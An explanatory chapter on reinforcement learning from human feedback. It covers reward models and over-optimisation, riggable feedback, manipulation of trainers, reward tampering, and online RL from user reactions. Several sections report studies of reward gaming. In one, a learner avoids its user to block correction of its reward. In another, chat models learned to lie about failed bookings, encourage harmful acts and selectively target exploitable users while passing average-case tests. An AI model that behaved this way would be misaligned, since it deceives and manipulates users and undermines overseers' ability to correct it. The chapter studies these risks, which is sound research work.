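A learner that works from screen images may need thousands of hours of practice, more than any trainer can watch. Developers therefore usually collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, freeze the model and let the learner train on its scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits it with making large language models much more helpful and truthful. Developers can collect all the judgements before the learner trains (offline RLHF) or collect more as the learner changes (online RLHF). TAMER also fits a model to a trainer's presses, but it keeps updating the model for as long as the trainer keeps pressing.

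### What freezing gains and loses

The judgements are usually comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips and fitted a function r̂ that gives each step a number. They assumed that the probability of someone preferring clip 1 is

exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)),

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. If r̂ gives one clip of the robot dog a total of 2 and another a total of 1, the owner should choose the first 73% of the time. The program adjusts r̂ until the choices people really made are as probable as possible. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it works much like the ratings of chess players.

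The main benefit of a reward model is that it reduces the human feedback a learner needs, by a factor of about a thousand according to Christiano and colleagues' estimate. For one Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, a task for which they had no reward function.

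A frozen model also meets the first four commitments of a fixed reward function by construction, so standard algorithms and their guarantees apply. But they apply to the rewards the model outputs, which the person might no longer agree with.

Suppose the owner compares clips from the dog's early walks and nearly always prefers the one that ends closer to the door. The model learns to score closeness. The dog then learns to get the top score on every step by standing with its nose against the door frame. None of the early clips showed this behavior, so the model could not learn that it was wrong. An owner giving live feedback with a remote control would have pressed −1 within seconds.

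### Over-optimisation

The dog at the door frame is an example of over-optimisation, in which further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality that the score should measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the score from the large one, which they called the gold score.

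The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the program generated n replies and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the choice of replies has moved from the original model's. The gain per unit of distance starts at α and shrinks at a rate set by β. The total gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

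Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall by themselves. Choosing the reply with the highest score favors replies that the model overrates by chance. But if the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as true quality does, half of the predicted gain is real, so quality should still rise. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from replies unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

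More data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the real improvement:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the developers allow, σ the spread of true quality among possible replies, and p the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and, in this model, give no information about any others. The learner can therefore do no better than pick the best reply among those compared, and the expected best of N normally distributed values grows only like √(2 log N). With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on what the learner can gain by 37%. K should therefore grow with log(pM), since optimising harder than that adds risk without raising the limit.

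Real reward models do generalise to replies nobody compared, so the bound might have been irrelevant in practice. But Aouad and colleagues tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and the peak gold score followed the predicted √(log M) closely, with R² between about 0.95 and 0.99. (For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.)

For live feedback, the more important assumption is that someone picks the comparisons without knowing how good the replies are. But a live trainer judges whatever the learner has just started doing, and if training is working, those behaviours are increasingly the better ones. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work.

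### Early judgements and continuing judgements

Christiano and colleagues had already found that the timing of judgements matters. In their system, the learner usually practised while people compared clips of its recent behaviour and the program refitted the reward model. For comparison, they ran a version that collected all its judgements at the start of training, when the learner was still behaving more or less at random.

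This version did badly. In the game Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers' explanation is that early behaviour covers only some of the situations a better player meets, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward. They concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback as the learner improves.

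In these tests, however, the judgements came from a program with access to the true score. The program applied the same reward function throughout training, whereas a human trainer might tire or raise their standards. Freezing the reward model early is therefore harmful even when the feedback can rightly be treated as fixed, because the model has been trained on too little behaviour. If real trainers' feedback also depends on the policy, that is a further problem.

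A reward model that keeps changing brings back some of the difficulties of a moving target. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms partly because these work better with a changing reward. One compromise is to train in rounds, freezing the reward model during each round and refitting it between rounds. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into k rounds should add βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same across rounds. Going from one round to two then adds as much as going from two to four. Refitting doesn't reduce the loss from random errors, which their formula includes in α.

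Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, again with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the gains flattened after the third and some over-optimisation always remained. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the learner from its original state each time worked best. Learners that carried on from an over-optimised policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

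I would expect pooling to work less well with a human trainer.

Wolf and colleagues' stand-in always applied the same standard, so old and new comparisons never conflicted. But an owner may prefer the cautious dog in the first round and the quick one in the fourth, and a model trained on comparisons from both rounds then has to fit two different standards.

Updating can also be almost continuous. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updated both the reward model and the language model as choices arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched an offline version that used 200,000. It also estimated its own uncertainty and used the estimates to guide exploration, so the timing of the feedback accounts for only part of the reduction in labels.

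### Stopping to ask the expert again

When expert judgement is scarce, developers have to decide how often to collect it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied this on two tasks with no objectively right answer. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for a proposed AI alignment research project. A copy of the model being trained served as a cheap, weak grader. A stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans) stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed critique of each story or plan and scoring it out of 100.

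They first trained each learner directly on the expert's scores, which took up to about 100,000 gradings. This raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, which they treated as the maximum possible gains. Training on the unimproved weak grader recovered only 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans. Even these figures depended on the expert, because the researchers used the expert's periodic checks to decide when to stop.

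In the first version of their method, the grader itself stays frozen and only its instructions change:

1. The learner trains on the weak grader's scores for 50 steps.
2. The expert scores about 100 of the learner's latest pieces.
3. If the expert's scores haven't clearly fallen, training continues.
4. If they have, training stops. The expert critiques fresh work, a program turns the critiques into a better marking guide for the grader, and training resumes.

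The second version fine-tunes the grader on the expert's critiques and scores. These graders held up better under optimisation, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps rather than waiting for a decline.

| Grader | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 8% | 39% |
| New marking guides | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
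| Fine-tuned, fewer samples | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, more samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Marking guides helped with the stories, but only until the first update. For the plans, they did no better than the unimproved grader. Fine-tuning was clearly the better use of the expert's time.

Ye and Benton then retrained the story writer from scratch on graders from different rounds. Graders from the second and third rounds could recover the full gain, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, could not. This refines the lesson from Pong by showing that a frozen grader can be good enough for a whole training run, provided its training data included the kinds of behaviour the learner will arrive at. But somebody has to train a learner first to find out what those behaviours are.

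The form of the feedback also mattered. A grader trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, even though it had as many samples as the most successful grader. A grader trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both. This is a bad sign for feedback given by remote control, since a press of +1 carries even less information than a score out of 100.

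Developers also cannot easily tell in advance when a grader will fail. In some later rounds, the weak grader's scores still correlated positively with the expert's when the expert's scores started to fall. The correlation is measured on the learner's current work, which changes as training continues.

The experiments included no human experts, and most methods had only one or two runs. The stand-in's scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points, but it used the same instructions throughout and scored each story with no information about how the learner usually wrote. A human expert who had read 3,000 of the learner's stories might well judge the next one differently.

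### Carrying live ratings into later training

*GUIDE*, the system that collected mouse ratings from 50 people, applies the same idea to real-time reward. While a person rates the learner, a neural network learns to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the person leaves, and the learner trains for another ten minutes with the network's predictions in place of the ratings. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the feedback follows some function H(s,a) = f. But they note that people's criteria often change during training, which this function can't represent.

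The participants had no training in the method. They taught learners to bowl, to find treasure in a maze, and to catch a fleeing opponent. To allow for reaction time, the program matched each rating to what the learner was doing two seconds earlier in bowling and one second earlier in the mazes. In the two maze tasks, the success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than with the researchers' adaptation of Deep TAMER. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. The researchers checked the feedback network mainly by looking at its predictions for a few new episodes, so it is hard to tell how much the network contributed after the person had left.

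*Pref-GUIDE* reuses the recordings from those 50 people and changes only the steps after recording. It assumes that a person's ratings drift over ten minutes but are fairly consistent over a few seconds. It takes ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairwise comparisons, counting two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. It then fits a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

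The dog that greets visitors shows why this might work. If the owner reports exact advantages, her ratings depend on what the dog usually does:

| Dog's habit | Bark | Stand | Sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always barks | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Always sits | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Sitting is rated 5 higher than standing within each period, but averaging ratings from both periods can rank standing above sitting. Comparing ratings from the same period removes the owner's changing baseline. The baseline cancels exactly only when both ratings concern the same state, and in a maze the learner moves a considerable distance in five seconds.

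A second version combines the evaluators' reward models. Each model scores two pieces of behaviour, and a final model learns from the share of models that score each one higher. The learners then trained without human input for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes.

For the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, one person's comparisons alone gave better results than GUIDE on all three tasks. For all 50 people, single-person comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding the treasure, presumably because some people's ratings were poor. Voting did best for both groups, and in the mazes it even beat a detailed reward function designed by experts. Combining everyone's comparisons to train one model worked better in bowling but worse in the mazes.

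Voting suits these experiments because all 50 people were teaching the same task. It would not help an owner who wants her own dog to lie down at the door if the other 49 owners wanted something else, because they would outvote her.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Fitting a model to people's comparisons of clips doesn't settle what the model's outputs represent. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. On the robot dog's path, only the door and the garden give any reward, so a clip of the dog walking from tile 1 to tile 3 has a total of 0, and so does a clip of it walking back. If this assumption were right, the owner would choose between the two clips at random, but she will almost certainly prefer the first.

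Knox and colleagues propose that people judge each step by its optimal advantage, meaning how far it falls short of the best step available. With γ = 0.9, both forward steps score 0, while the two steps back score −1.9 and −1.71. Adding up each clip's scores and applying the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip a 97% chance of being preferred. In earlier work, Knox and others found that this account describes real people's choices better than total reward does.

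If this account is right, the number that RLHF fits to each step estimates the optimal advantage, although developers call it a reward. As with a frozen baseline, mistaking the advantage for a reward is harmless if the best action in every state scores exactly 0, and it can even help. In 100 small grid tasks, Q-learning learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward, because each advantage already reflected what the step would lead to.

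Comparisons between clips of equal length don't fix the reward's zero point. Adding 2 to every step raises both totals by the same amount, so both versions predict the same choices and fit the comparisons equally well. But the addition changes which behavior earns the dog more. Forward steps now earn +2 and the step back from tile 3 earns +0.1. Walking from tile 2 through the door is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, while pacing between tiles 2 and 3 forever is worth about 11. The fit has created a positive circuit even though the owner wasn't generous.

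A shift in the other direction makes every loop's total reward negative, so the learner tries to end the task as soon as it can. This works if a dog should go to the door, but not if it should keep patrolling the garden wall. Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 simulated runs. In 75 of them, adding up the fitted rewards led to different performance from taking the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those, the better method was the one they had predicted from the best loop's total and whether the task should end.

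One remedy is to let some clips continue past the end of the task and give every later step a reward of 0. This gives the learned rewards a fixed zero point and moves the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Christiano and colleagues avoided the issue by removing endings that depended on the learner's behaviour. If every episode lasts equally long, adding a constant to each step's reward can't favour one policy over another.

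Developers typically train chatbots by optimising each reply as though the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting γ = 0. This ignores the reply's later consequences if the fitted score is a reward. If the score is instead an optimal advantage, as in the reading above, it already includes those consequences, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

All the preferences in these simulations came from the advantage formula, with the best possible policy as the baseline. That baseline never changes, so one fixed function can represent it. The people who trained the virtual dog seemed to judge it partly against its recent behaviour. If people compare clips the same way, judgements from different weeks have different baselines, and adjusting the zero point once won't correct for that.

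## Learners that can change the feedback they will receive

The learner's behavior can change the trainer who watches it, and therefore the feedback she gives next. This breaks the fourth commitment of a fixed reward function, that the learner cannot alter the rule that assigns reward.

The robot dog could get more +1 presses in three ways. It could walk to the door, as its owner wants. It could change her standards or beliefs, for example by stumbling about for a week until she praises any step that doesn't take it into the garden, or by entering the garden only while she is looking at her phone. Or it could change the recorded number by stepping on the remote control's + button.

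Suppose an owner trains a dog to walk to the door, pressing a button to record her praise. When the dog earns praise by the standards she already has, the training is working as intended. If the dog stumbles for a week and she lowers her standards, her presses still record her opinion accurately, but the dog has helped to form that opinion. If the dog steps on the button, her opinion stays the same and the record is wrong. A cover over the button would stop the dog from pressing it, but wouldn't stop the dog from lowering her standards.

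If praise becomes more frequent after clumsy walks, an algorithm that credits earlier actions with later rewards can make clumsy walks more likely, even if the dog doesn't plan to influence the feedback it receives.

### Steering the trainer's answer

Suppose the owner wants the dog either to lie on its mat, an easy goal that can yield 10, or to find her keys, a hard one that can yield 2. The dog doesn't know which. If it asks honestly, she says "keys" with probability 0.8, so asking is worth

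0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

If the dog can steer its owner's answer, perhaps by asking when she is too tired to care about the keys, she says "mat" every time and the dog gets 10. A learner that maximises the reward it ends up with will therefore steer her answer. But the steering produced the rule that gives the 10. If lying on the mat is worth nothing to an owner who wants her keys, and the chance that she would honestly have said "mat" is 0.2, then judged by her honest answer, lying on the mat is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average.

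In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give two conditions that rule out such steering, one more fully than the other. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R|h) that it assigns to each candidate reward function R after a complete history h.

A process is unriggable if the learner's policy does not affect the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by how likely the learner is to end up with each. The dog's process is riggable, because asking honestly gives an average of 0.8 "keys" and 0.2 "mat", while steering gives "mat" alone.

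A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, which the learner can discover but not change:

P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ)P(μ|h), summed over the possible environments.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the parent they ask first tells them.

| What the child knows beforehand | Learning process |
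|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, each has a one-half chance of saying "banker", so the child can't make either career more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career, rather than any fact about the world.

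Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, and so the same best behaviour. The counterpart can be odd. For the child whose parents answer independently, it includes an environment where the true reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

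They then tested the pitfalls with Q-learning on a grid of twelve squares. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching some money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1. Until the learner asks a parent, it uses the average of the two reward functions. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this learner with one that pursued whichever reward function the mother would name.

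| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner did | Reward it expected | Reward by the mother's word | Comparison learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, all combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

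The learner could predict that the mother would say "banker", but it still made the trip to ask her because only an answer it had heard would count. Going straight to the money would have been better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an unriggable process never leads the best policy to do this, and that every riggable process would lead the best policy to do it under some relabelling of its reward functions.

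When both parents would say "doctor", the learner did better by its own count if it never asked. The process in the last row was unriggable, but the learner still consulted the wrong parent, so unriggability isn't enough. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program can reverse its goal before the toss. Each goal keeps a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program does best to reverse the goal and lose on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

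Their remedy is for the learner to maximise the reward function the trainer would have chosen if the learner had followed some fixed, harmless policy. They compare this with telling a program to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the program on. The program can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no evidence about what the person would have written.

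The learner then has to estimate what would have happened, and the designer has to decide much in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This includes learning from an owner with a remote control, because every press modifies the process.

### Which self should judge

Influence counts as steering only if the owner already had an honest answer. If her wishes change, it is harder to say what the learner has done wrong. Carroll and colleagues model this situation as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which each cognitive state θ has its own reward function. Because the learner's actions can change θ, the same act can earn different rewards before and after the learner influences her.

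In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he dislikes them, and showing him one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, who scores the next one +100. If each step counts by Bob's standards at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. In discounted terms, if doing nothing always scores 0, influencing Bob forever is worth

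−100 + 100γ/(1 − γ),

which is positive for any γ above 0.5 and reaches 800 at γ = 0.9.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose standards count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Changing the person can pay |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Early views can become locked in |
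| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person's standards improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Influence that pays at once remains |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
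| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every version the person could become, none of which may prefer inaction | Often allows only inaction |

They place TAMER under real-time reward, although it also fits the myopic row because its horizon is zero. They liken standard RLHF to final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when any persuasion in it has already affected them.

A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing that person's later standards, but it can still serve the person badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his new standards give each step a reward of −10. Similarly, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns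 his preferences, it will pull him back whenever he begins to doubt them.

The reward values alone don't determine which of Bob's selves is right. Suppose the AI system offers Bob exercise instead, which he dreads at first (−100) and then comes to love (+100). The decision process is identical, yet many people would now side with the later Bob. A designer has to judge which changes are legitimate, because the reward functions don't include that information. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a general theory of changing selves.

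Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that requiring every self to approve will tend to favor inaction, which always passes. They regard influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and propose limits on it. These include limits on how much conflict the system may cause between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and on how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back from the end. The limit on dissatisfaction has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the believer has no regrets. The other limits would have to protect him, and someone still has to decide how strict they should be.

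A system also has to infer the person's standards from behaviour that it may already have influenced. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request to an assistant may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated choices don't prove an independent preference.

### Short horizons and welcome influence

With γ = 0, the system has no incentive to change Bob, because it counts the initial −100 and none of the later gains. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of standards and can't return to the first. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward by the new standards than it ever could by the old ones, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon will favour influencing the person. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes more steps than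 the learner considers.

But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system with a horizon of one step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes the incentive for manipulation that is rewarded only later, but it can also lead the system to ignore the delayed harm of manipulation that is rewarded immediately.

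A learner can also influence its trainer in useful ways. If the dog hesitates on a wet tile and the owner realises that the path is slippery, her next press will be better informed. Sophie's glances between objects likewise helped people see when she needed guidance. The whole purpose of a teaching program or a therapy chatbot may be to change the person using it.

Designers can also influence trainers, though not always as they intend. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried to make people's comparisons easier to learn from by changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The new wording significantly shifted the answers, but towards the preference model based on optimal advantage rather than the intended one.

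### Tampering with the reward process

The dog that steps on the remote control corrupts the process that turns its owner's standards into numbers, without changing the standards themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides such tampering into changes to the reward function itself, including the feedback that trains it, and changes to the information that the function receives. The paper does not count exploiting a badly written rule as tampering.

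Programmed rewards are vulnerable to both. Some versions of the game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable learner could use it to set its own score. A self-driving car could exploit a fault in its satellite receiver to appear to be at its destination. Removing the human trainer therefore doesn't secure the fourth commitment, although a learner has fewer ways to interfere with a program on a protected computer than with a person who talks to it all day.

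Everitt and colleagues study the problem on a small grid where a learner should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Passing the user corrects the mistake. The learner can also step on two special tiles to switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard learner that plans well sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

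One remedy is for the learner to judge its plans by its current reward function, even for times when that function may have changed. It then gains nothing merely by making its future reward function more generous. If it foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, though, it still has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. It has no such reason if it plans as if it would always keep its present reward function. In that case it doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

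Another remedy, close to uninfluenceable learning, is for the learner to treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. The learner then gains nothing by corrupting the evidence, but it needs a correct model of how the trainer's feedback relates to what she wants. It may also go too far to get evidence, and Everitt and colleagues mention that such a learner might forcefully interrogate its user. They also consider the counterfactual remedy that Armstrong and colleagues tested.

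Tampering with the inputs needs different remedies. In a second version of the grid, the learner can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The learner in *MONA* that blocked a camera with a box did something similar. A reward function that examines the whole history could detect the taping. It could also score the learner's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image, since a learner that put the picture there can keep track of where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

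These remedies work less well when the reward comes from a live trainer than when it comes from a program. The learner has to use the current reward function to evaluate steps it hasn't taken, but an owner with a remote control responds only after each step. The designer must therefore fit a reward model, which introduces its own errors. The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the learner's actions, whereas an owner's standards also determine what she does herself, such as whether she shuts the garden gate. Everitt and colleagues analyse a learner's incentives and leave it to later work to test whether practical algorithms act on them.

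### Language models trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when some of the users rating it are easy to exploit. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on these, and repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings levelled off.

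The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations in four settings, and the model replied only once or twice in each.

| Setting | How users were exploitable | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | They liked support for harmful wishes | To encourage drinking, theft or violence |
| Booking | They couldn't see that the booking had failed and disliked hearing about errors | To lie about success or talk them out of booking |
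| Advice on a risky choice | They gave higher ratings after doing the harmful thing | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | They liked agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown little of it in most settings. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and avoid the word "tampering", because the model mostly exploits flaws in users' existing standards without changing their values. In the therapy and politics settings, the model earns praise that a wiser user would withhold. When it lies about a booking, it changes what the user believes. The advice setting comes closest to changing the person, since the model's reply affects what users do, and their experience then affects their ratings. The model could not alter the recorded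 rating in any of the settings.

Most real people would not approve of a therapist encouraging them to steal, so a second version of the therapy experiment used a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and treated the other 98% properly. At first, the users' profiles described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned to target the exploitable users even faster. When all conversations opened identically, the model had to tell users apart by how the conversation developed, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of the others.

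This is a serious problem for anyone checking such a model by its average behaviour, because its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity often barely changed. When 2% of users were exploitable, the differences disappeared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from a 2026 project with participants in the US, the UK and India, more directly measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change.

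Williams and colleagues also tested two ways to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but had little effect on behaviour in therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it mostly replaced lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that training a model to be truthful can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

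The experiment shows that such behaviour can emerge, but not how often it would. The booking tool always failed, and the researchers acknowledge that it was unrealistic for harmful choices to lead to better ratings. The result also complicates the case for short horizons, since the model learned this behaviour with a horizon of only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps didn't make the behaviour much worse, but that training was unstable, so it is weak evidence of what a model would learn with a better long-horizon method.

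In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a weaker version of the effect with audiences that they hadn't set up to reward harm. They trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media readers. Approval and deception often rose together, but not always. One model's rate of misrepresenting products rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%, and its rate of disinformation in social-media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. The other model's social-media disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though its posts became more popular. When real people compared the second model's new sales pitches with its old ones, they preferred the new ones in 520 of 925 choices. This shows that the pitches did become more appealing, but not that deception was the cause.

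In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. There therefore seem to be real users like the exploitable minority that Williams and colleagues simulated, though these observational data can't show whether training on users' ratings produced Claude's replies in those conversations.

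## User reactions as reward in deployed language models

Companies can now train a language model on its users' reactions. These include a programmer keeping or deleting code an assistant wrote, a chatbot's user tapping a heart, and a shopper buying something or complaining. The robot dog's owner chose +1 herself, but engineers have to write a rule that turns a programmer's deletion into a number.

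### From a reaction to a number

Call the user's reaction y and the engineers' rule g. The expected reward after a history h is then

E[r|h] = Σ g(y)P(y|h), summed over the possible reactions.

The rule g assigns the same number to the same user reaction until someone rewrites the rule, while the probabilities P(y|h) still depend on a person. The reward is therefore a fixed function of the user's behaviour, but not necessarily of the model's.

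Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published a simple example. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain suppose that the model should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They give +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion is worth

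0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. With rewards of +1 and −1 the threshold would be 50%, and with +1 and 0 the model would always suggest something. The programmers' reactions could be identical in all these cases, so it is the engineers who decide how often the model interrupts.

Cursor's actual rule also accounts for the size of the suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

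Now suppose programmers come to trust the model and stop reading its suggestions closely, so they accept a particular one 50% of the time instead of 30%. Its expected reward rises from 0.05 to 0.25, although neither the suggestion nor the rule has changed.

The rule also has to cover cases where the user doesn't respond. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system in which the editor reports a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who is still reading a long suggestion after ten seconds is therefore counted as having rejected it.

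### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor uses the same approach for Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

1. People use the current version, and the software records billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from their sessions.
2. A program turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights.
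3. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse at something else.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours. It has to be short because the policy-gradient update requires reactions to the version being trained, and older data would make over-optimisation more likely. Each user works with a frozen model for a few hours at a time, so this is training in very short rounds. A slow rise in users' standards should do little harm within a round, because nearly all the reactions are to the same version.

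Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor was testing its own product, and its account gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. The share of edits kept can rise because the model writes better code or because it attempts fewer difficult edits.

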